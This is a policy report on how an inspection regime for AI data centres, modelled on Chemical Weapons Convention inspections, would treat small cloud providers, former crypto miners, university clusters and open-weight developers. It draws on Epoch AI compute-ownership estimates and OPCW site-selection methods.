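# Small AI cloud providers, smaller laboratories and open-weight developers under an inspection regime

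## The proposal to inspect AI facilities, and the smaller firms it would reach

Under an inspection regime, outside officials visit sites to check that the owners follow agreed rules. Arms-control treaties have relied on such visits for decades, at missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical works. Some researchers now want similar inspections of the data centres where companies build and run the most capable AI models. One template is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, under which inspectors have visited ordinary commercial chemical plants since 1997.

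Most of the discussion concerns a handful of very large companies, but AI work also goes on in firms that rent out computing power, in former cryptocurrency mines, on university machines, in smaller laboratories and among developers who give their models away. Nobody has yet run an inspection regime for AI, so any account of how these operators would behave under one is a forecast based on the chemical precedent and their current conduct.

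AI computing runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. A developer makes a model in a training run, in which a large number of GPUs process data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall those copies, whereas it can alter or withdraw a model whose weights it keeps on its own servers. Because chips differ in power, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, so a hundred chips twice as powerful as an H100 count as 200.

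### How a routine chemical inspection works

A routine inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a declaration and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Each year, a plant that makes or uses certain chemicals above a set quantity declares its activity to its own government, which passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, give 31 March as the deadline for filing the previous year's activity with the OPCW. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security hosts and escorts the inspectors, according to its *Lessons learned from industry inspections*.

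The OPCW then picks the sites. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the British national authority's guide for companies, describes an algorithm that weighs the risk a site poses, judged from its declaration, and whether and when inspectors last came. A plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals in bulk gets at least 120 hours' notice. The British authority telephones the company as soon as it hears of an inspection, then writes with the inspectors' names, their arrival time and what they want to see.

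Two to four inspectors usually come. British officials meet them at the airport, check their passports and equipment against the OPCW's written mandate, and take them to the plant. There a company representative briefs them for up to three hours, because they arrive knowing little about the site beyond the declared figures. They agree a plan with the company and walk through the production units, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and sometimes disused buildings. The company may protect trade secrets through what the treaty's practitioners call managed access. It can cover equipment, log off computers that have no bearing on the inspection, or let the inspectors choose at random which filing cabinet to open.

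After the walk, the inspectors compare the declaration with production records, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. At an ordinary organic-chemical plant, they check records for the previous calendar year and up to the day of the visit, and the inspection lasts at most 24 hours. Within another 24 hours they draft a report, which the company and the national escorts can correct before anyone signs it. A final report usually follows in about two weeks.

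Most discrepancies are small, such as a wrong address or product code, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. An "uncertainty" is much more serious. Inspectors record one when missing records or blocked access prevent them from confirming that the site is clean. It reflects on the whole country, and in Britain the company may face prosecution. For undeclared sites, the treaty provides the challenge inspection, which lets any member state demand a visit to any site in another member state with 12 hours' notice. According to the British guide, no state has ever used it. The routine system therefore depends heavily on firms declaring themselves, which is a significant weakness when operators are small and little known.

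### The Uppsala proposal

The most direct attempt to apply this experience to AI is Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which came out of a research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April 2026. They used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They set aside whether the United States and China would ever sign an AI treaty and asked what inspections such a treaty would need.

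In their data, the two states in a bilateral treaty inspect each other in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties use a standing institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which uses the same 99 mechanisms, reports that institutions carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the set.

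The three researchers therefore propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW in its dealings with industry. Its main work would be continuous monitoring through electricity-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use and data that operators volunteer. Visits would be secondary. An anomaly in the monitoring data or a request from a member state could trigger one, and "top-tier facilities" would receive them routinely. An unusual computing pattern could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states tend not to accuse a violator that a great power protects.

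Under the chemical treaty, a small plant above the threshold may receive a routine visit simply because the algorithm selected it, but under the Uppsala design a small data centre would normally receive none. Information about it would come from its electricity supplier and chip vendor, and inspectors would visit only if something looked odd or a state asked. The firm would therefore be under suspicion from the start, which seems likely to make it more defensive than a chemical company expecting a scheduled check.

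Andersson Sundén and his co-authors name three places where the analogy with arms control fails:

- Civilian and military uses are harder to separate. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one GPU cluster can train both a medical model and a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.
- Inspectors would be hard to hire and keep. Those at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
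- The technology changes too fast. The CWC's 1997 procedures still largely work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months.

Chemical inspectors already deal with dual use, since the OPCW inspects ordinary plants whose versatile equipment could also make weapons. They check whether output matches the declaration and whether anyone is making a banned substance. For a GPU cluster, a fair equivalent of the first check is to compare the number of chips and the hours they ran with what the operator declared. The second check has no equivalent so far, because there is no agreed list of forbidden models and no simple test for one. The pay gap may be the more stubborn problem for smaller operators, because an inspectorate short of engineers would send the ones it had to the largest sites.

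The Indian Express' opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* favours IAEA-style verification, based on monitoring computing power, for only the most capable systems. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further, towards shutting down AI research and development, though its drafters call many of their numerical thresholds guesses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that people can easily download, copy and modify many advanced models. That objection applies most strongly to open-weight models, because inspecting the facility where a developer trained a model does not control the copies.

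David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what a data centre computes are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Such a treaty would depend on physical visits much more than the Uppsala design does.

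### What exists in December 2026

No treaty on the inspection of AI facilities is in force, neither Washington nor Beijing has announced talks on one, and none of the steps described here would let foreign inspectors into data centres. In September the two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements from both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Ahead of the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The summit brought promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain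 chip row*. President Trump opposed global AI regulation there, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

Even the incident channel lacks a source of information, because no US federal law obliges AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides them among several agencies. Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, though these visits were not inspections.

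Over 30 political leaders have backed the creation of an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The article also summarizes Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's suggestion that middle powers make access to their markets conditional on testing and independent audits. The OPCW has studied how AI could help people design chemical weapons, but it is no substitute for such an agency because, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, it cannot compel a private company to submit its model evaluations for review.

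The main instrument in the United States is the White House accord of 29 September, which executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control: a company's own monitoring, an internal team to check it, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not assign a federal agency to supervise it. No specialised cloud provider or smaller laboratory signed it.

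Bills in Congress go further but would mostly affect the largest companies. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Another bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would apply only to systems that took over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which would exclude nearly every small laboratory. Both bills concern models and their operators, and neither creates a programme of routine site visits. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects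 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to keep the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

An export-control rule that Washington is preparing would reach smaller firms than any other plan. Operators of data centres abroad would have to check who owns and controls their customers if the site can supply more computing power than roughly 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Existing operators covered by the rule would have 90 days to obtain licences. A small cloud provider could fall under this know-your-customer rule years before any inspection.

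### The smaller operators

A neocloud is a company, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out GPU computing power for AI. Its customers do most of the training, so an inspector who visits a neocloud is largely checking the customers' work. Some neoclouds offer bare-metal rental, in which the customer rents a whole physical server and the provider runs no software of its own on it. Such a provider may be unable to answer an inspector's questions even if it wants to.

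Former cryptocurrency miners that moved into AI already had buildings and large electricity connections. IREN, for instance, began as the bitcoin miner Iris Energy and now also sells AI computing. Their history complicates the grid monitoring that the Uppsala researchers favour, because a mine and a GPU cluster can both draw heavy power around the clock.

University clusters serve many research groups at once, usually with public money. The University of Bristol runs one of the larger ones, Isambard-AI. The owner of a university cluster, its funder and the person who starts a training run are often three different parties, and a declaration would have to identify which of them is responsible for its accuracy.

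Smaller laboratories and open-weight developers are the most varied group. Canada's Cohere trains its own models on a far smaller scale than OpenAI or Google. Other developers publish weights but have little or no commercial business. Not all open-weight developers are small, since Meta has also published weights.

The argument for expecting trouble from these operators is that they lack compliance staff, have little public reputation to lose, and in some cases reject oversight on principle. Operators short of staff would file late or faulty declarations, which chemical inspectors treat as errors to correct, and the British authority will visit a company beforehand to help it prepare. Operators that object on principle would refuse inspection, and help with forms would not change that. On reputation, Cohere is a partial counterexample. It endorsed a French-led declaration on AI safety, and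 Canada's government has announced a $1.6 billion investment in it, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* With a government as an investor, Cohere has a good deal to lose. But the safety declaration is not binding, so Cohere's endorsement is weak evidence of how it would receive an inspector.

### Evading, resisting and being absorbed

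An operator evades inspection if it unlawfully fails to declare a cluster that the rules cover, or if it deliberately splits one cluster among several subsidiaries so that each falls below the threshold, the size at which the duty to declare begins. A firm that is simply small is not evading. The evidence would be chip purchases or power use with no matching declaration, or a reorganisation soon after a threshold takes effect. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The case illustrates how hard proof can be, because an allegation does not establish that a firm broke the rules.

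An operator that resists is known to the authorities and openly opposes the law or refuses to comply. It may decline to file, turn inspectors away, withhold records, go to court or campaign against the law. American practice allows a lawful form of resistance at chemical plants. The rules on routine inspections in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 CFR Part 716*) include a section on consent and warrants.

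An operator is absorbed when it complies because the law or its business partners make refusal too damaging. The term does not refer to a takeover by a larger company. An absorbed operator files on time, names a contact for inspectors, opens its records and corrects its mistakes, though it may complain throughout. The pressure can also come from a lender or chip supplier that demands proof of compliance. A neocloud that sues over a rule while still filing its declarations is resisting and complying at the same time, and its filings are a better guide than the lawsuit to what inspectors would find there.

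## How much AI computing power lies outside the largest companies

Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. The other 29% belongs to dozens of specialised cloud providers and an unknown number of other firms, laboratories and public bodies. These smaller owners make up nearly all the firms an inspectorate might visit, so their number would largely determine how many inspectors a regime needs. Their share limits how much computing power the regime would miss if some of them never declared their chips.

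### What the five hyperscalers own

The 71% is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how many AI chips exist and who has them. It is the combined share of the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch estimates how many chips the main makers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then allocates them to owners.

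The chips that Google and Amazon design are easy to assign to owners, because the two companies kept nearly all of them until the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are harder to assign. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, which make Microsoft the biggest buyer, and checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta report spending on equipment and buildings. It also adds 3 to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they pay less per chip than other customers. By this estimate, the five companies hold around 60% of Nvidia's computing power. Their share of the overall total is 71%, partly because of the chips that Google and Amazon design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about 5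 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and almost as much as everyone outside the five combined.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the five companies held about two-thirds of the world's computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, under both "Oracle" and "Other", and had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents. Removing a million from a total of 21 million raises a holding of 14.2 million from 68% to 71%, so the correction may explain most of the change in the five companies' share. The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit, because it compares chips by the number of 8-bit calculations they can theoretically perform, and two chips with the same rating may do quite different amounts of real work.

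Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership share because the data were incomplete, and later evidence is mixed. Nvidia said its growth in the three months to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, which would lower the five companies' share. But shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Google no longer keeps all of its TPUs, since the AI developer Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself.

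The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If 2026 kept to that pace, the stock would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, up from about 20 million a year earlier. Any share given for the end of 2025 is therefore a share of a stock less than half the size of today's.

### What remains after the known holders

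Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The 29% outside the five hyperscalers is about 5.8 million, but much of that belongs to other large companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 in two data centres near Memphis. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 781,000 in operation. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 for training in September 2025.

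Chinese customers own just over 5% of the world total, or about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch calculates this by adding Huawei's output to the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold through official channels. The figure combines China's largest technology companies with much smaller firms and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips come out of the unallocated remainder, because Epoch assumes that smugglers obtained them through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, and that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

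| Holder, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese customers, official channels | about 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave, in operation | 781,000 | 4% |
| Smuggled into China (median) | 660,000 | 3% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla | 120,000 | under 1% |
| Everyone else | about 2.7 million | 13% |

The last row is what is left after subtraction, so it includes the errors in all the others. The smuggling range alone would move it between 1.8 million and 3.1 million. As a rough check, Epoch separately says that about a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold belongs to owners it does not list individually. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a quarter of that is about 3.3 million. The rows for Tesla, smuggled chips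 and everyone else add up to 3.5 million. This agreement shows that the subtraction is sound, but it does not test the sales estimates, because both figures depend on them.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remainder. Nvidia comments only on its biggest customers, and it often sells through server makers and distributors, so even Nvidia has to estimate where many of its chips end up. Epoch lists the likely owners as neoclouds, "sovereign AI" projects, companies that buy their own machines, and scientific research organisations. Sovereign AI is Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States promote in their own interest, and it accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so the categories overlap and cannot be added together.

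Counting clusters one by one finds far fewer chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists Nvidia clusters by operator, using company filings, supercomputer rankings and press reports. On 1 July 2026 it included about 461,000 deployed chips of the H100's generation and about 120,000 of the newer Blackwell generation. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the total is roughly 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Much of the gap exists because Air Street Press does not estimate cloud fleets whose owners publish nothing. An inspectorate without declarations would start from a similar list and face the same gap.

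### The neoclouds

Neoclouds are probably the largest group in the remainder, and they are growing faster than any other part of the cloud industry. Their revenue reached $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 223% more than a year earlier, and passed $25 billion for the whole year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). Synergy, a market research firm, expects growth to average 58% a year until 2031.

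These totals may include companies that are not neoclouds in the ordinary sense. Synergy Research Group's 2025 release, *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, names OpenAI as the largest member of the group, although OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power from others. The 2026 release describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a distinct category but does not make clear whether the revenue total excludes them. If the total includes them, the firms that own and rent out GPUs earned well under $25 billion.

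Nobody has a reliable count of neoclouds. Besides the best-known names, Epoch says only that there are "at least dozens more". Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, profiled 14 providers for the consultancy Analysys Mason and noted that two were not strictly neoclouds: Vultr also sells ordinary cloud services, and Vast.ai is a marketplace for other people's GPUs. Vast.ai would be an awkward case for an inspector because its suppliers own the machines. There are better numbers for data centres. ABI Research, a market research firm, counted 558 run by neoclouds in 2025 and forecasts more than 2,200 by 2035.

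Neoclouds vary greatly in size. CoreWeave reported in its IPO filing that it had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, 53,000 a year later and 250,000 at the end of 2024. For 2025 it disclosed only its electrical capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts by December. Epoch estimated the number of chips from that capacity, the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and the power a server needs for each GPU, which is about 1.5 kilowatts for H100s and 2.3 for the newest chips. It arrived at about 497,000 GPUs, equivalent to 781,000 H100s (90% range 758,000 to 805,000). As a check, Epoch calculated that such a fleet should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

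CoreWeave also held chips that were waiting for power at the end of the year. Epoch counts 497,000 GPUs in operation and 79,000 in storage, but gives a total of 520,000 instead of 576,000. The operating figure is therefore safer to use, though it understates what the company owns.

CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave has an interest in making this claim, and Epoch does not say whether it refers to chips, power or revenue. Epoch's brief review found no other neocloud close to CoreWeave in size, and Epoch puts the revenue of Nebius and Lambda at small fractions of CoreWeave's. If the claim holds for chips, the next 15 firms together own fewer than 781,000 H100-equivalents, an average of at most about 50,000 each. Voltage Park, a smaller American provider, has 24,000 chips of the H100's generation,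 which is consistent with that estimate. Still smaller providers may own a few hundred.

The number of firms may fall as the industry grows. Fierce Network's *Neoclouds ride a runaway revenue growth train to 2030* reports that analysts expect many of the startups to fail or sell themselves to rivals. An inspectorate would then have more sites to visit but fewer companies to deal with.

### Former cryptocurrency miners

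Some neoclouds are former cryptocurrency miners, including CoreWeave, which started out mining Ethereum. Network World's *Neoclouds gain momentum in a supply-constrained world* (2026) names IREN and TeraWulf among the miners that have made the change, and Synergy lists Core Scientific among the leading neoclouds. The term covers both miners that buy GPUs and rent them out and miners that lease a building with power and cooling to a company that brings its own GPUs, a difference that matters a great deal for inspection.

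IREN buys chips, while Core Scientific, TeraWulf and Cipher have mostly acted as landlords. Air Street Press lists an IREN order for 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, equivalent to perhaps 125,000 H100s, but in July 2026 it still classed the order as announced, not installed. Core Scientific's main tenant is CoreWeave. Epoch credits the chips in a leased building to the company that controls them, so Core Scientific's AI halls add to CoreWeave's total and very little to its own. Synergy's revenue figure may count the same chips twice, in the fees CoreWeave collects from its customers and in the rent it pays to Core Scientific.

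A landlord of this kind would have almost no computing power to declare, but it would still hold the keys and the electricity records, and inspectors could not enter without its cooperation.

Announcements are also a poor guide to size. Among the most powerful Nvidia systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own processors, Air Street Press found about 100,000 GPUs deployed, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million only announced. Nscale, a British neocloud, had committed to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GPUs that it had yet to install. Such a firm would look like one of the largest in the world if it declared its orders, but could rank near the bottom if it declared only the machines it was running.

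### Public and university clusters

Public research machines are much smaller than their reputation suggests. Germany's JUPITER, the largest European one in Air Street Press' count, has 23,536 GPUs, each about equal to an H100, or roughly 0.1% of the world total. The count also includes Switzerland's Alps, Italy's Leonardo, Spain's MareNostrum 5, France's Jean Zay and Bristol's Isambard-AI. The United States is building on a larger scale. Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre near Chicago, is due to get two machines, Solstice and Equinox, with 110,000 GPUs between them.

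National supercomputers are the easiest clusters to find. Governments usually publish the exact number of chips in them, whereas Air Street Press had to estimate the sizes of the large private clusters. If every operator published its chip count, as JUPITER's does, inspectors could check declarations against public documents before visiting a site.

Such lists rarely include ordinary campus clusters, and many researchers use hardware that the lists omit entirely. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is on course for about 6,500 mentions in AI research papers in 2026. Epoch's totals cover chips designed specifically for AI, so they probably leave out most of these cards. A regime that counted only data-centre chips would miss a lot of academic work, though most of that work is too small to matter for the risks inspection is meant to address.

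Telecommunications companies and smaller laboratories also run clusters of this medium size. Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Munich, Korea's Naver has 4,000, and E2E Networks in India has 1,024. The French laboratory Mistral began operating a cluster of 13,800 GPUs in 2026. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 35,000 H100-equivalents, more than JUPITER has, so Mistral is one of Europe's larger operators despite its modest size as a company.

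### Owning chips and using them

All the shares so far describe who owns the chips, but the owner is often not the company using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable in the world, own almost none of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 600,000 for xAI. These estimates have wide ranges, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million.

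Together the five developers use about 6.1 million. Not all the chips sold by then were running, because a new chip takes weeks or months to install. Epoch puts the operating total at about 16 million if the delay was three months and 12 million if it was six. The five therefore used between 38% and 51% of the computing power in operation, and Epoch judges that they used less than half. It lists smaller developers of language models, firms that run open-weight models for customers, image and video generators, biology, robotics and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds as likely users of the rest. It does not estimate how much each used, so even the approximate amount used by smaller laboratories is unknown.

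Computing power can pass through several companies before anyone uses it. Crusoe, a neocloud, and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the site of a large data centre in Abilene, Texas. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing power there, and OpenAI uses it. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year, as part of a wider deal. An inspector checking xAI's declaration at Colossus 1 would therefore mostly find Anthropic's models.

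The neoclouds' small share is hard to interpret because ownership figures don't show who uses the chips. A neocloud with 2% of the world's chips may be running work for OpenAI or Meta, which already have to deal with regulators, or for hundreds of customers no official has heard of.

### How many firms inspectors would need to visit

Seven firms, the five hyperscalers plus CoreWeave and xAI, owned about 78% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Tesla adds a little over half a percentage point. To reach 80%, inspectors would also need to cover firms that own about 350,000 more H100-equivalents. Four firms with 100,000 each or ten with 35,000 each would be enough. Inspectors would likely need to cover between ten and twenty firms in total, some of them probably Chinese. If Epoch's earlier figure of two-thirds for the hyperscalers were closer to the truth, the total would be between twenty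 and forty.

To reach 95%, inspectors would need to cover a further 3.4 million H100-equivalents beyond the eight named firms. The number of firms this would add depends almost entirely on how large the remaining owners are. If they held 50,000 each, roughly the average suggested by CoreWeave's comparison with its rivals, the list would grow to about 75 firms. If they held 10,000 each, it would grow to nearly 350. The lower total is more plausible if a few large companies hold most of the chips in China, which seems likely, though Epoch's data are not enough to confirm it.

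Those numbers depend on finding every owner. Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to declare them, and at Epoch's median estimate these chips are 3% of the world total. Inspectors would have to reach the owners of almost all other chips to get to 95%. At the top of the smuggling range, 1.6 million, they could reach at most 92%. If China stayed out of the regime, its official chips would be out of reach too, and the ceiling would be about 92% even at the median estimate. In either case, the regime would fall short of 95% even if every small Western cloud provider cooperated.

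A rule covers many more firms when it sets its threshold by cluster size than when it aims to cover a share of total computing power. Washington's planned export rule would apply from roughly 750 H100s, or about 300 Blackwell GPUs. At exactly that size, up to 3,600 owners could hold the 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the unallocated remainder. The real number must be lower because many of the owners are much larger, but it could still be many hundreds.

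## How chemical weapons inspections treat small plants

A threshold of about 750 H100s could bring hundreds of owners into an AI inspection regime. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers many more sites. In 2015, 4,278 plants making ordinary organic chemicals were open to routine inspection, and the OPCW had the budget to visit 169 of them. The treaty leaves out the smallest producers, and the OPCW uses a weighted lottery to choose which of the rest to inspect.

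### Thresholds and exemptions

The treaty groups chemicals by how directly they lead to a weapon and how much ordinary industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as sarin, and their immediate ingredients, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 contains direct ingredients with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains less direct ones that industry makes in large quantities. About 85% of inspectable sites fall outside these schedules (OPCW, 2012). These "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk.

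| Category | Yearly output above which the owner must declare | Yearly output above which the OPCW may inspect | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams, for research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
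| OCPF | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 137 |

Inspection thresholds are ten times the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals and about seven times for Schedule 3, although India's National Authority describes the ratio as generally ten. For most other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), both thresholds are 200 tonnes. The exception is a site that makes between 30 and 200 tonnes of a phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemical and little else, which must file a declaration every year but is not subject to routine inspection.

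The research exemption covers Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous category. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year in total, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, does not have to declare the work to the OPCW and receives no routine inspections. Under US Bureau of Industry and Security rules, the government must agree site-specific inspection procedures with the OPCW before a new facility makes more than 100 grams a year.

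Small laboratories may still need permission from their own government. Britain requires a licence to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals, with a few exemptions. It issued licences to 11 organisations in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Only two of them could produce the chemicals.

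Exempting small quantities makes sense in a treaty concerned mainly with armies, which need tonnes of an agent. A similar exemption for AI research would be based on the assumption that a small amount of computing can do only a little harm. That is plausible for most academic experiments, but less so for modifying an open-weight model, which can take far less computing than training one and produces a model that anyone can copy.

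Some exemptions don't depend on size, so a very large refinery can avoid a duty that applies to a small maker of speciality chemicals. Explosives makers, oil refineries, producers of hydrocarbons and polymers, and plants that use biological processes have no duties under the OCPF rules. For Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemicals, only the producer has to file a declaration, so a soap manufacturer that buys them doesn't have to declare them.

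In Britain, many more organisations report on their chemicals than are inspected. The national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025, 66 of them declared bulk organic production, nine declared Schedule 2 activity and one declared Schedule 1 activity. Another category covers 253 organisations whose quantities are too small for individual declarations, and officials add these quantities up into national totals. Britain sets no minimum quantity for these reports, so even a very small user of a Schedule 2 chemical must report. OPCW inspectors visited three of the bulk organic sites that year.

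### How the OPCW picks a plant

When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the OPCW drew a country first, giving each the same chance, and then a plant within it. A plant in a country with three such sites was far more likely to receive a visit than an identical one in a country with three hundred. Since 2008 the OPCW has drawn plants directly, and in 2012 it began sorting them into pools first. Gulay and Forman (2024), two OPCW officials, set out the method with the 2015 selection as their example:

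1. The OPCW gives each plant a relevance score. Within each country, it ranks the plants that inspectors have never visited and divides them into thirds. The highest-scoring third goes into Pool A, the middle third into Pool B and the lowest into Pool C.
2. It merges the national groups into three worldwide pools and puts previously inspected plants into Pool D.
3. It draws 20% of the year's inspections from Pool D. In 2015 that meant 34 of the 169.
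4. It draws the other 135 from the plants never inspected, taking 85% from Pool A, 10% from Pool B and 5% from Pool C, or roughly 115, 13 and 7 plants.
5. If the draw takes a country over its annual limit, the OPCW gives the surplus inspections to other countries.

Officials check the data and run several simulations before the final draw, and the Director-General then runs the selection program.

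The relevance score, which the OPCW calls A15, is a product of five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of organic-chemical plants at the site, M reflects the site's output range, and G reflects its main product group. P depends on whether the site makes phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemicals, and A on whether it has been inspected before. The exponent on N favours small sites, since a site with four plants scores eight times as high as an otherwise identical site with one.

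This protection is weaker in countries with few plants, because the OPCW ranks each plant only against others in the same country. A modest plant can reach Pool A if the country's few other plants are smaller, while the same plant in a country with hundreds of large sites might fall into Pool C. If an AI inspectorate also ranked clusters country by country, a university machine in a small country might receive more inspections than a much larger neocloud in the United States.

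OPCW reviews suggest that the score steers inspections towards higher-risk plants, though not very strongly. In 2017, high-relevance plants were 16% of inspectable sites and received 37% of inspections, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2018), which made them about three times as likely to be inspected as other plants. In the plan for 2022, they were 22% of sites and 40% of inspections, which made them about 2.4 times as likely. One likely reason for the decline is that each year's inspections leave fewer high-relevance plants that inspectors have never seen, as the 2018 review noted.

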